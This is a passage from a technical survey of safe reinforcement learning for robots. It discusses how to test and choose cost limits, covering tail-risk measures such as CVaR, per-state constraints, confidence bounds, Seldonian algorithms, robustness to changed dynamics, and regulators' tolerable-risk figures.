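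Even BCRL's compliance on this task is doubtful, because its normalised cost of 0.79 has a standard deviation of 2.10. If every result had been between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could hardly have exceeded 0.5, so some results must have been well over the limit.

Only CAPS and BCRL had average costs below 1 in all three groups. Their returns were almost equal in Safety Gym and Bullet, but in MetaDrive BCRL's return was 0.69 and CAPS's was 0.38. CCAC failed in different ways in two of the groups. In Safety Gym, its cost was far over the limit. In MetaDrive, it used only 7% of its allowed cost, but its return was below that of the worst recorded episode.

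Small differences in this table, such as the gap of a few hundredths between RCDT and BCRL, deserve little weight because different groups can report quite different results for the same method. On the same eight Bullet tasks, Bai and colleagues report a return of 0.61 and a cost of 0.77 for CDT, which makes it safe on average, while Brahmanage and Kumar report a return of 0.68 and a cost of 1.04, which makes it unsafe.

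### Requested against realised cost

A better test of an adjustable policy is to request many limits and plot the realised cost against each one. The designer can check three things on the plot:

- Every point should be on or below the diagonal, where realised and requested cost are equal.
- The realised cost should rise as the limit rises, until extra cost brings no more return.
- The return at each limit should be close to that of a policy trained for that limit alone.

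The requested limits should also extend above and below the training range, because an operator may not know where the range ends. A policy given an unfamiliar limit should preferably err towards caution.

Liu and colleagues ran most of this test on CDT. They fixed the target return and varied the target cost, first within the range of costs in the data and then above the highest recorded cost. Within the range, the realised cost rose with the target and stayed below it. Above the range, the realised cost levelled off, so CDT remained safe but didn't use the extra allowance. A simpler policy, which imitated the recorded actions with the episode's total cost as an extra input, adapted reasonably well within the range. Above it, the policy's cost rose sharply on the Car-Run task and its return fell on the other tasks.

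This is reassuring about requests that are too loose, but strict requests matter more for safety. How CDT handles requests above the recorded costs doesn't show how it would handle one below the lowest recorded cost, where the data contain no safe episode to copy.

The walking robot of Bohez and colleagues failed the test at the upper end of its training range, where going slightly beyond the range doubled its power penalty. A plot of speed alone within that range would not have shown any problem. Comparing the robot's policy with separate policies revealed that it used extra power at every speed.

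### Budgets close to zero

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, May 2026) tests a range of safety budgets and finds failures at the strictest ones. It studies agents that adapt to a new task without changing the network's parameters. The network receives the history of its earlier episodes in the task and the remaining budget as inputs, but it can still choose an action whose likely cost is over that budget.

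The Q-Barrier method checks each candidate action before the agent acts. Several critics predict the action's future cost, and the method takes the highest prediction. If that prediction exceeds the remaining budget by x, the method multiplies the action's weight by exp(−x). Otherwise, the weight stays the same. With a budget of 5, an action with a predicted cost of 4 is unaffected, while one with a predicted cost of 7 keeps 14% of its weight. The agent then picks an action at random according to the weights, so it can still choose one that is over budget.

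In the sweep, Q-Barrier had the highest total return in four of five environments and met the budget at most levels. Most violations occurred at budgets close to zero, where, as Kwon and colleagues point out, even a small cost can exceed the budget. The soft weighting may also contribute, because if every candidate action is over budget by the same amount, all their weights shrink equally and the check changes nothing. A version that blocks over-budget actions entirely has a similar problem, because when no candidate is within the budget, it can only take the one with the lowest predicted cost.

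This exception matters because an operator might request a budget near zero when people are close to the robot. Testing only at the standard DSRL limits, which start at 10, wouldn't reveal it. A designer who expects such requests should test the policy at near-zero budgets and keep a separate, very cautious policy as a backup.

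## What does meeting the limit guarantee?

A policy can meet an expected-cost limit and still have episodes with very high costs. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. A steady policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while an erratic policy is unsafe at every step of one episode in 40, for a cost of 1,000, and has no cost in the rest. Both average 25 per episode, so both meet a limit of 25. But over the worst 5% of episodes, the steady policy averages 25 and the erratic one averages 500.

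### Chance, CVaR and per-state constraints

Let C be the total cost of one episode. A chance constraint limits how often C exceeds d:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

The erratic policy exceeds 25 in 2.5% of episodes, so it passes if δ is 5% and fails if δ is 1%. The size of the excess makes no difference, so the result would be the same if each bad episode had a cost of 26.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* replaces this probability with a smooth bound that is easier to train against. The bound needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the episode cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance constraint holds whenever

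μ + σ√((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d.

With δ = 5% and d = 25, a policy with a mean cost of 10 passes if σ is at most 3.4. If its costs followed a bell curve, σ could be as high as 9.1. The bound is stricter because it has to hold for every distribution of costs.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. The constraint is CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1

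and F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes stays at or below. Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020), in *SAMBA*, use an equivalent form:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/α

An algorithm can adjust the threshold ν while it trains the policy. For the erratic policy and α = 5%, the minimum is 25/0.05 = 500, at ν = 0.

Some papers, including *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also write CVaR as the average of all costs at or above F⁻¹(1 − α). This is correct only when ties are negligible, and ties at zero are common when the cost counts unsafe steps. The erratic policy's 95th percentile is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so this formula averages over all episodes and gives 25, which doesn't reveal the danger.

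A CVaR constraint is stricter than a chance constraint with δ = α. If more than 5% of episodes have a cost above 25, the average cost of the worst 5% must also be above 25. A limit on the mean restricts CVaR only loosely. If the mean cost is 25 and no episode has a negative cost, the worst 10% of episodes can have an average cost of up to 250.

A per-state constraint instead requires

h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t,

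where h is positive in unsafe states, such as those inside a hazard. It rejects the steady policy as well as the erratic one, because no amount of safe driving makes up for an unsafe step.

### How bad are the worst episodes?

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran trained policies for 100 new episodes each and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this average, an estimate of CVaR, is within the cost limit of 25. They tested nine combinations of a standard algorithm and a navigation task, and none was tail-safe. The worst 10% of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

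| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Of the five algorithms, only CPO met the limit on average, but its cost distribution has an unsafe tail. The worst 10 of every 100 episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost, and the other 90 average about 6. The other four algorithms exceeded the limit on average, perhaps because they trained for only 1 million steps. Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million and got mean costs close to 25 on a similar task, so longer training might shrink some of the algorithms' tails.

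Ten episodes are also a small sample for estimating a tail. The erratic policy's true CVaR for the worst 10% is 250, but there is an 8% chance that none of 100 episodes is bad, and the estimate would then be 0.

### Training against the tail

WCSAC, an early CVaR algorithm, assumes that costs follow a bell curve so that it can calculate CVaR from their mean and variance. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that this approach can fail when costs have a long tail or several peaks. For the erratic policy, WCSAC would put the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at 347 instead of 500, and that of the worst 2.5% at 390 instead of 1,000.

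OQ-SAC, the algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming test, avoids this assumption. Each of its three cost critics predicts 16 quantiles of an action's future cost, which together describe the whole distribution. The penalty on the action is λ times the average of the four largest quantiles. Suppose one action has 13 quantiles at 0 and three at 40, while another has all 16 at 10. Their means are 7.5 and 10, so an ordinary critic, which predicts the mean, would give the first action a smaller penalty. The averages of their four largest quantiles are 30 and 10, so OQ-SAC gives the first action a larger penalty.

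While collecting data, the agent also shifts its actions slightly towards those that might be better than the critics' average estimates. A quarter of the critics' training data comes from the 10% of recorded steps with the highest costs.

Tetteh and Fleming fix λ by hand for each task, at 20 to 30 for walking and running and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation. OQ-SAC therefore penalises tail cost with a fixed weight, and training does not adjust that weight towards the value that a limit of 25 requires. The table compares its costs with those of SAC-Lagrangian.

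| Task | OQ-SAC mean | OQ-SAC worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian mean | SAC-Lagrangian worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 1.0 | 70 | 97 |
| Ant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 58 | 358 | 55 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 99 | 397 | 45 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | 88 | 468 | 49 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | 20 | 204 | 8 | 76 |

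OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. It was not tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks. On PointPush1 it met the limit on average, but nearly all its cost came from the worst 10% of episodes.

Focusing on the tail doesn't seem to explain the successes, because a version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost was also tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Stronger constraints didn't help on PointGoal1, where Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including adding the remaining budget to the state and using a multiplier driven by CVaR. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130.

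They suggest that the tail is controllable only when a policy can often be safe and earn a high return in the same episode. On HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode they examined was safe, with a median return of 2931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes combined safety with a high return. This explanation fits the results, but all the successes were on walking and running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so some other difference between these types of task could be responsible.

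Return can be a poor indicator of rising costs in the worst episodes. In a single-run test on PointGoal1, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 when the number of hazards increased from one to eight, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes rose from 41 to 177.

### A multiplier for every state

A per-state limit needs a separate multiplier for each state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states. Earlier methods therefore used the gradient rule to train a neural network that outputs the multiplier λ(s) for any state s. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why these multipliers oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. They still lag behind the policy, and raising λ(s) near a hazard can also raise it in safe states nearby.

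Their method, ALaM, starts from F(s), the discounted number of future unsafe steps from state s. Requiring F(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state rules out all unsafe steps. ALaM then makes two changes:

- **Quadratic penalty:** Where the constraint is active, the policy's penalty is λ(s)F(s) + ρF(s)²/2. With λ = 2, ρ = 4 and F = 0.5, the penalty on a small further increase in F is λ + ρF = 4. The pressure on the policy has doubled before the multiplier has moved, much as the proportional term does in PID control.
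- **Regression:** The network learns to match a target for each state, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), which is also 4 here. The gradient rule would instead nudge the network's parameters, with less predictable effects on λ(s).

The method raises ρ by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5.

The experiments use a looser constraint, F(s) ≤ 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that allows a steady rate of one unsafe step in 1,000. The tolerance also lets the multipliers fall again. F can't be negative, so if the limit were exactly zero, a multiplier's target would never be lower than its current value.

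On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost among eight methods. The earlier multiplier network oscillated heavily, and a version of ALaM without the regression step also oscillated, but less. The learned multipliers around an obstacle rise as the robot speeds up, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

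However, the comparison measures safety by average episode cost, which can't show whether the limit held in each state. The convergence proof is also a weak guarantee for a neural network, because it assumes that return is concave and F is convex in the policy itself. In an ordinary CMDP, occupancy measures provide the convexity that such proofs need, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is difficult to extend to per-state limits.

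### Long violations and short ones

Both the chance constraint and CVaR depend only on the episode total. If a robot takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, neither shows whether it clips a hazard 25 times or sits inside one for 25 steps in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that does, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC (the abstract also prints it as EMMC). It works as follows:

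1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
4. Keep the worst share of batches, such as 10%, and average them.

For a 1,000-step episode, the value in step 2 is 0.001 for 25 isolated unsafe steps and 0.025 for 25 in a row.

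Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC on Circle2D, a small task in which the best point lies inside a forbidden region. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. At level 1, SAC-Lagrangian had a lower final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (3.32 versus 9.39) but a higher EMCC throughout training. In the middle third of training, its EMCC was 0.63 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.22. A designer who looked only at final costs would miss SAC-Lagrangian's long violations during training.

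But an algorithm with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian drove straight through the forbidden region, yet its EMCC at level 2 was the lowest of the five algorithms because it crossed quickly. It finished with a cost of 9 per episode, and nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give exactly its EMCC of 0.18. The maximum in step 3 also tends to grow with the number of episodes in a batch, so comparisons should use the same batch size for every algorithm.

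### How many episodes does a test need?

To check a limit on mean cost, a designer can run the policy n times and calculate an upper confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that is valid for any distribution. If episode costs lie between 0 and 1,000, then with 95% confidence the true mean is at most

measured mean + 1,000 × √(3.0/(2n)).

With 100 episodes, the added margin is 122, which is too large to prove that a policy meets a limit of 25, even if it never incurred a cost. For a policy with a measured mean cost of 20, the proof would need about 60,000 episodes.

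Student's t-test needs far fewer episodes because it uses the measured spread of costs. If the standard deviation is 10, its margin with 100 episodes is only about 1.7. But the t-test assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which may not hold when disasters are rare. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 3% of episodes and no cost in the rest, for a mean of 30. There is a 22% chance that 50 episodes will all have zero cost. The measured mean and spread are then both zero, so the policy passes the test even though it breaks the limit. That 22% chance is well above the test's nominal error rate of 5%.

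*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if its guarantee relies on no false assumptions, and semi-safe if its guarantee relies on a false but reasonable one, as guarantees based on the t-test do.

A limit on how often violations occur is simpler to test. If a policy commits a violation in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean episodes the designer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Many studies use 100 episodes, which can only show that the rate is below about 3%, even if all of them are clean.

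Showing that a policy's violation rate is at most one in 1,000 takes 2,995 episodes without a violation. A test designed to allow one violation takes about 4,740 episodes in total. A good policy can still fail the first test: one with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 2,995 episodes.

Testing several policies and deploying whichever passes makes errors more likely. If 20 policies all have a true rate of one in 1,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the test of 2,995 clean episodes. Dividing the 5% error rate among them restores the guarantee, but each policy then needs 5,989 clean episodes. *SNPL* (2025) reduces the number of episodes needed by discarding weak candidates first and calculating joint confidence bounds for the rest. If none passes, it keeps the existing policy.

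### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build the test into the learning algorithm. They name their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If D is the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns and g a measure of harm, a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

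For a CMDP, g(π) could be J_c(π) − d. The probability is over the data, so the guarantee is about how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, while any single policy it returns either meets the limit or doesn't.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm splits the data in two, chooses a candidate policy using one part, and calculates an upper confidence bound on its harm using the other. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The bound is calculated on separate data because the algorithm may have chosen the candidate because it looked safer on the first part than it really is.

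Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before meals and was not allowed to make dangerously low blood sugar more frequent. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this limit, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed none in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. By the 3/n rule, 200 trials without a failure imply, with about 95% confidence, that its failure rate in this simulation is below about 1.5%.

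The data can come from an older policy, which avoids running an untested one. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) weights each old episode by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it, then applies a t-test. This works best for short episodes or small policy changes. If the new policy is 1% more likely to take each action in a 1,000-step episode, that episode's weight is about 21,000, and a few episodes can determine the result.

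A designer can't simply add such a guarantee to someone else's policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a policy that a third party has trained.

### When the conditions change

Relying on any of these tests means assuming that the policy will face the same conditions in use. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, were among the first to study what happens to costs when conditions change. They trained agents that met their cost limits on ten simulated tasks, then changed physical properties such as the length of a pole or a walking robot's thigh. As the changes grew, costs rose further above the limits and returns fell.

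Their remedy replaces the expected cost with the worst case over a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics:

maximum over p in 𝒫 of J_c(π, p) ≤ d

The agent acts only in the standard simulation, but at each step the simulator also calculates the next state under three altered versions. The cost critic learns from the worst of these outcomes, and the multiplier responds to that worst-case cost. The agent can also use the worst case for reward. Mankowitz and colleagues added this method to two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, and tested the agents on alterations not seen in training.

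| Worst case used for | D4PG return | D4PG excess cost | DMPO return | DMPO excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Planning for the worst return hardly reduced the excess cost, while planning for the worst cost cut it by more than a third. But the limits listed for four of the tasks are 0.1 or 0.115, so even the best agents had an average excess about as large as the limit. Robust training can also be too cautious, as on one walking task where it kept costs well below the limit.

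### Shielding under hidden changes

A worst-case policy has to handle every possible condition. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead infers its current conditions as it moves. A model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand. The agent fits the weights to its recent experience, so it can adapt to changes such as a slippery floor without retraining.

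When the robot is near a hazard, a shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts a margin for prediction error:

score = predicted safety distance − 2LΓ

L measures how quickly the safety distance can change. Γ is an error bound from conformal prediction, which ranks recent errors. For a 2% failure rate and 99 past errors, the basic method sets Γ to the 98th smallest error. With L = 1 and a predicted distance of 0.10, the shield allows an action if Γ is 0.03 but blocks it if Γ is 0.06. The robot takes one of the highest-scoring safe actions. If no action is safe, it takes the one with the highest score.

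Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the failure rate of the error bound and ε reflects how often no safe action is available. They use δ = 2%. Even with ε = 0, that allows 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, although they train the agents with a cost limit of zero. With ε = 5%, it allows 69. The proof also assumes that the error bound stays accurate while the dynamics change.

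The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests had more obstacles and used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training objective that discourages costly actions, and achieved one of the best trade-offs between return and cost on all four tasks. The rival algorithms did worse even though they received the true physical values. CPO and Saute RL kept costs low, but at the expense of return.

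The method made episodes take about 5% to 45% longer to run. These results also come from simulations, with only three training runs per method. The model needed 1,000 recorded episodes before training, and Kwon and colleagues warn that users may trust the guarantees in conditions the recordings don't cover.

### A frontier that changes order

Policies can also rank differently in the real world than on a frontier measured in simulation. If every policy's cost rises by the same percentage, dominance doesn't change, although route C breaks a limit of 25 once costs rise by more than 25%. But some policies depend more than others on the simulator being right. If C and D pass close to hazards at speed, E leaves more room to brake, and the real floor is slippery, the costs of C and D could rise more than E's and change the ranking.

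| Route | Simulated cost, return | Real cost, return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| B | 10, 5 | 14, 5 |
| C | 20, 12 | 40, 10 |
| D | 50, 15 | 90, 11 |
| E | 30, 11 | 32, 11 |

C dominates E in simulation, but E dominates both C and D on the real floor. With a limit of 25, the robot should now take B. With a limit of 35, it should take E, which the designer may have deleted because it was dominated in simulation.

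Training makes such surprises more likely because it favours policies that score well for any reason, including simulator errors. The simulator is therefore more likely to underestimate the cost of a policy on the simulated frontier than the cost of an average policy.

Mankowitz and colleagues report a reversal of this kind. On a walking task, agents trained with and without the worst-case cost constraint all met the limit in the standard simulation. When the robot's thigh length changed, only those trained with the constraint still met it. A designer could look for these reversals by keeping policies that are only slightly dominated in the standard simulation and measuring the frontier under several altered ones. Showing that the violation rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 episodes without a violation under each set of conditions.

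## How should the cost limit be chosen?

A designer could choose the cost limit d from an outside safety standard, the shape of the frontier, or people's judgements. The designer could also set a provisional limit and let training relax it for a specified penalty. Only an outside standard is based on the harm itself, so it is the best basis for a maximum. The frontier is more useful for deciding how far below that maximum to set d.

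### Tolerable risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures for how much risk of death is tolerable. An annual risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but whoever creates it must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls the figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, also treats tolerability of risk as central to its decisions.

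The framework combines a limit on risk, based on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, with a comparison between the cost of each safety measure and the harm it would prevent. HSE finds both inadequate alone, because limits can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and cost-benefit comparisons set no upper bound on risk.

A designer can combine a penalty and a limit in the same way by maximising J_r − wJ_c subject to J_c ≤ d. On the five routes, with d = 25 and w = 0.15, the robot always takes C. With the limit alone, it would use the spare allowance to take D, but the penalty prevents this.

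The upper limits are also much looser than normal practice. In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the maximum for workers, so an algorithm that used its whole allowance would expose workers to far more risk than construction did. For most hazards, HSE starts from good practice instead of a calculated risk. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs. The closest equivalent for a robot is a per-state constraint.

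### From deaths per year to cost per episode

To turn an annual risk of death R into a cost limit, a designer needs two more numbers: N, the number of episodes a year that expose the same person, and p, the chance that one unit of cost kills that person. If p is small, then

d = R / (N × p).

Suppose N is 10,000, p is one in a billion, and the robot can use mixtures of routes. Its limits are then as follows.

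| Standard | Annual risk of death | Cost limit d | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 15 |
| Maximum for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2.05 |

The usual benchmark limit of 25 would mean an annual risk of 1 in 4,000. That is within the maximum for workers but 2.5 times the maximum for the public.

The weak point is p, because few designers could estimate it well. If p were ten times higher, the public limit would fall from 10 to 1 and the best return from 7 to 2.5. N should describe the most exposed person, not an average one. If five identical robots expose the same person, each can use only a fifth of the allowance.

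A single limit on expected deaths may also not be enough. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 50-death accident at that frequency has the same expected number of deaths as one death every 100 years. A designer who wants to treat the two cases differently needs a separate constraint on large accidents.

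### Reading a limit off the frontier

If the designer can say how much reward they would give up to avoid one unit of harm, the limit should be where the frontier's slope falls to that value. For the routes, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at C, so any value between those two gives a limit of 20.

One possible price comes from HSE's cost-benefit analyses. In 2001, HSE used a value of about £1 million for preventing a death, and more for risks that people are especially averse to. It stresses that this isn't the value society would put on the life of a real person. With p at one in a billion, a unit of cost is worth 0.1 pence. If a unit of return earns the operator 0.5 pence, the price is 0.2 units of return, which selects C. HSE also allows analysts to deliberately give safety more weight. Tripling the price to 0.6 would select A.

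A designer who can't say how much return a unit of cost is worth might look for the knee, the point where the curve bends most sharply, but its location depends on the scales of the graph's axes. If a unit of return is drawn as long as a unit of cost, the curve turns by 21° at C and 6° at D. If a unit of return is drawn ten times as long, the curve turns by 34° at C and 45° at D, so the knee moves from C to D although the policies haven't changed.

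Another rule is to choose the point highest above a straight line between the two ends of the frontier. For the routes, that point is C, and stretching an axis doesn't change it. But adding a reckless route with a cost of 200 and a return of 16 moves the choice to D, even though a route that nobody would use shouldn't make the limit looser.

The more serious problem is that choosing the limit at the knee doesn't account for how bad the harm is. If every route's cost were 100 times higher, the same procedure would give a limit of 2,000. The frontier shows how much return would be lost under a stricter limit, but not how much harm people should have to accept.

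### Learning the limit from people

People may find it easier to recognise safe behaviour than to quantify it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer a constraint from expert demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint hard if its limit equals the lowest cost of any episode, and soft if the limit is higher.

Demonstrations often leave a soft limit uncertain. For example, an expert who must choose a single route and always takes C could have any limit from 20 to just under 50. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that human experts don't always obey the constraints they are meant to demonstrate. Even if an algorithm learns the right constraint, the policy it trains may not match the expert's, because Lagrangian training is sensitive to its settings.

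Li, Ruan and Geng instead use comparisons, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Their method, PbCRL, needs two kinds of label: which of two episodes is safer, and whether each episode is safe at all. From these it learns a cost function Ĉ, scaled so that the limit is 0. The model's probability that the first episode is the safer one is

1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂)).

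With learned costs of 1 and 3, for example, this is 88%.

Comparisons show the order of episodes by cost but not how far apart their costs are. Suppose a policy produces three episodes with true costs of 5, 15 and 100, and the limit is 20. The average cost is 40, so the policy is unsafe. A model could learn costs of −1.5, −0.5 and 1, with a limit of 0. These costs put the episodes in the right order and label each one correctly as safe or unsafe, but their average is −0.33, so the model would wrongly classify the policy as safe.

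PbCRL therefore adds what Li and colleagues call a dead zone, which pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above a margin δ instead of just above 0. If that raised the third cost to 3, the average would be 0.33 and the policy would fail. The margin needs tuning, since on two tasks δ = 1 worked best and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious. During policy training, the algorithm also adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

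The table compares PbCRL with PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs, and with a version that learned from comparisons without a dead zone. Each cell lists the return, then the cost.

| Task and limit | True costs | PbCRL | No dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.50, 20.70 | 23.41, 18.50 | 24.26, 26.97 |
| Push, 35 | 4.77, 36.17 | 3.20, 34.86 | 4.09, 41.85 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96, 38.25 | 8.73, 37.51 | 9.01, 50.78 |

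PbCRL met the limit on all three tasks, but the queries, up to 20,000 per method, were answered by a program that knew the true costs and the limit, not by people. The experiment therefore shows that PbCRL can recover a known limit from consistent answers, but it didn't test whether human answers would produce a defensible one. When 30% of the preference labels on Goal were wrong, PbCRL's learned costs were slightly further from the true distribution than those of the version without a dead zone.

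#### One limit for every task

Li and colleagues also tried a limit of 20 on every task. On Push, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 and PbCRL's fell from 3.20 to 1.77. On Button, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 8.96 to 2.62 and PbCRL's fell from 8.73 to 1.78. They conclude that limits should rise with a task's difficulty, because a uniform limit can be too loose to affect the policy on an easy task and impossible to meet on a hard one.

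This makes sense for a benchmark, which has to tell algorithms apart, but it is a poor rule for a real robot. If the cost counts collisions with people, a collision is just as harmful when the robot's job is difficult. A low return at the tolerable limit may mean that the robot isn't ready for that job. On the easy Walker2d task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was only 0.6% higher at a limit of 20 than at 5, although its cost was four times as high. A designer should choose the stricter limit there, even if the looser one is tolerable.

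### Relaxing a limit at a stated charge

Sometimes a designer has a limit in mind but doesn't know whether it is feasible or how much return it would sacrifice. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let training choose the policy and the limit together. They adapt the idea from supervised learning, where *Resilient Constrained Learning* balances the gain from relaxing a requirement against a charge that the user defines. For a provisional cost limit d₀, the problem is to

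maximise J_r(π) − h(x) over policies π and relaxations x, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d₀ + x.

Here h(x) is the penalty for raising the limit by x. (Ding and colleagues write the constraint as a minimum on a measure of safety, which is equivalent.) Training should relax the limit until the penalty for one more unit equals the return gained from that unit, which is the Lagrange multiplier at the new limit. Ding and colleagues prove that such a limit exists, and that it is unique if h is strictly convex, meaning that each further unit of relaxation adds a larger penalty than the last.

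In the routes example, the initial limit is d₀ = 10 and the penalty for relaxing it by x is h(x) = 0.05x². The marginal penalty is 0.1x, which equals the frontier's slope of 0.5 at x = 5. Relaxing the limit by 5 raises it to 15 and increases the return from 7 to 9.5, with a penalty of 1.25.

The method also works when the provisional limit is infeasible. If route A is closed and d₀ is 5, no policy can meet the limit, because the safest remaining route, B, has a cost of 10. The slope from B to C is 0.7, so the limit rises by 7, to 12. This is 2 units more than feasibility requires, because the extra return outweighs the charge for raising the limit further.

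A designer still has to justify h, which may be no easier than justifying d. The method also loses one of the main advantages of a limit, its independence from the size of the reward. If customers paid twice as much, the slope below C would double to 1, and the provisional limit of 10 would rise to 20 instead of 15.

With several constraints, the method relaxes a limit more when doing so adds more return. Suppose two identical floors have provisional limits of 10 and 30, and the same charge applies to each. The first limit rises by 5 and the second by only 1, so the people with the stricter protection lose more of it. The method is best suited to harms that a charge could compensate for, such as wear on a robot.

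### Is zero the only meaningful limit?

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong argue in *SB-TRPO* that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable". They accept positive limits for costs such as wear or battery use. For severe harms, they say, using a positive limit confuses defining the problem with tuning the algorithm, and the limit has to change from task to task. A limit of zero matches the actual goal. Because costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero also means that no unsafe step ever happens, whereas a policy can meet a positive limit on average and still have some terrible episodes.

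They also tested other algorithms with a cost limit of 15. On easier tasks, the algorithms became less safe without earning much more reward. On harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe. This is good evidence that 15 was a poor choice on those tasks, but it doesn't show that every positive limit is arbitrary.

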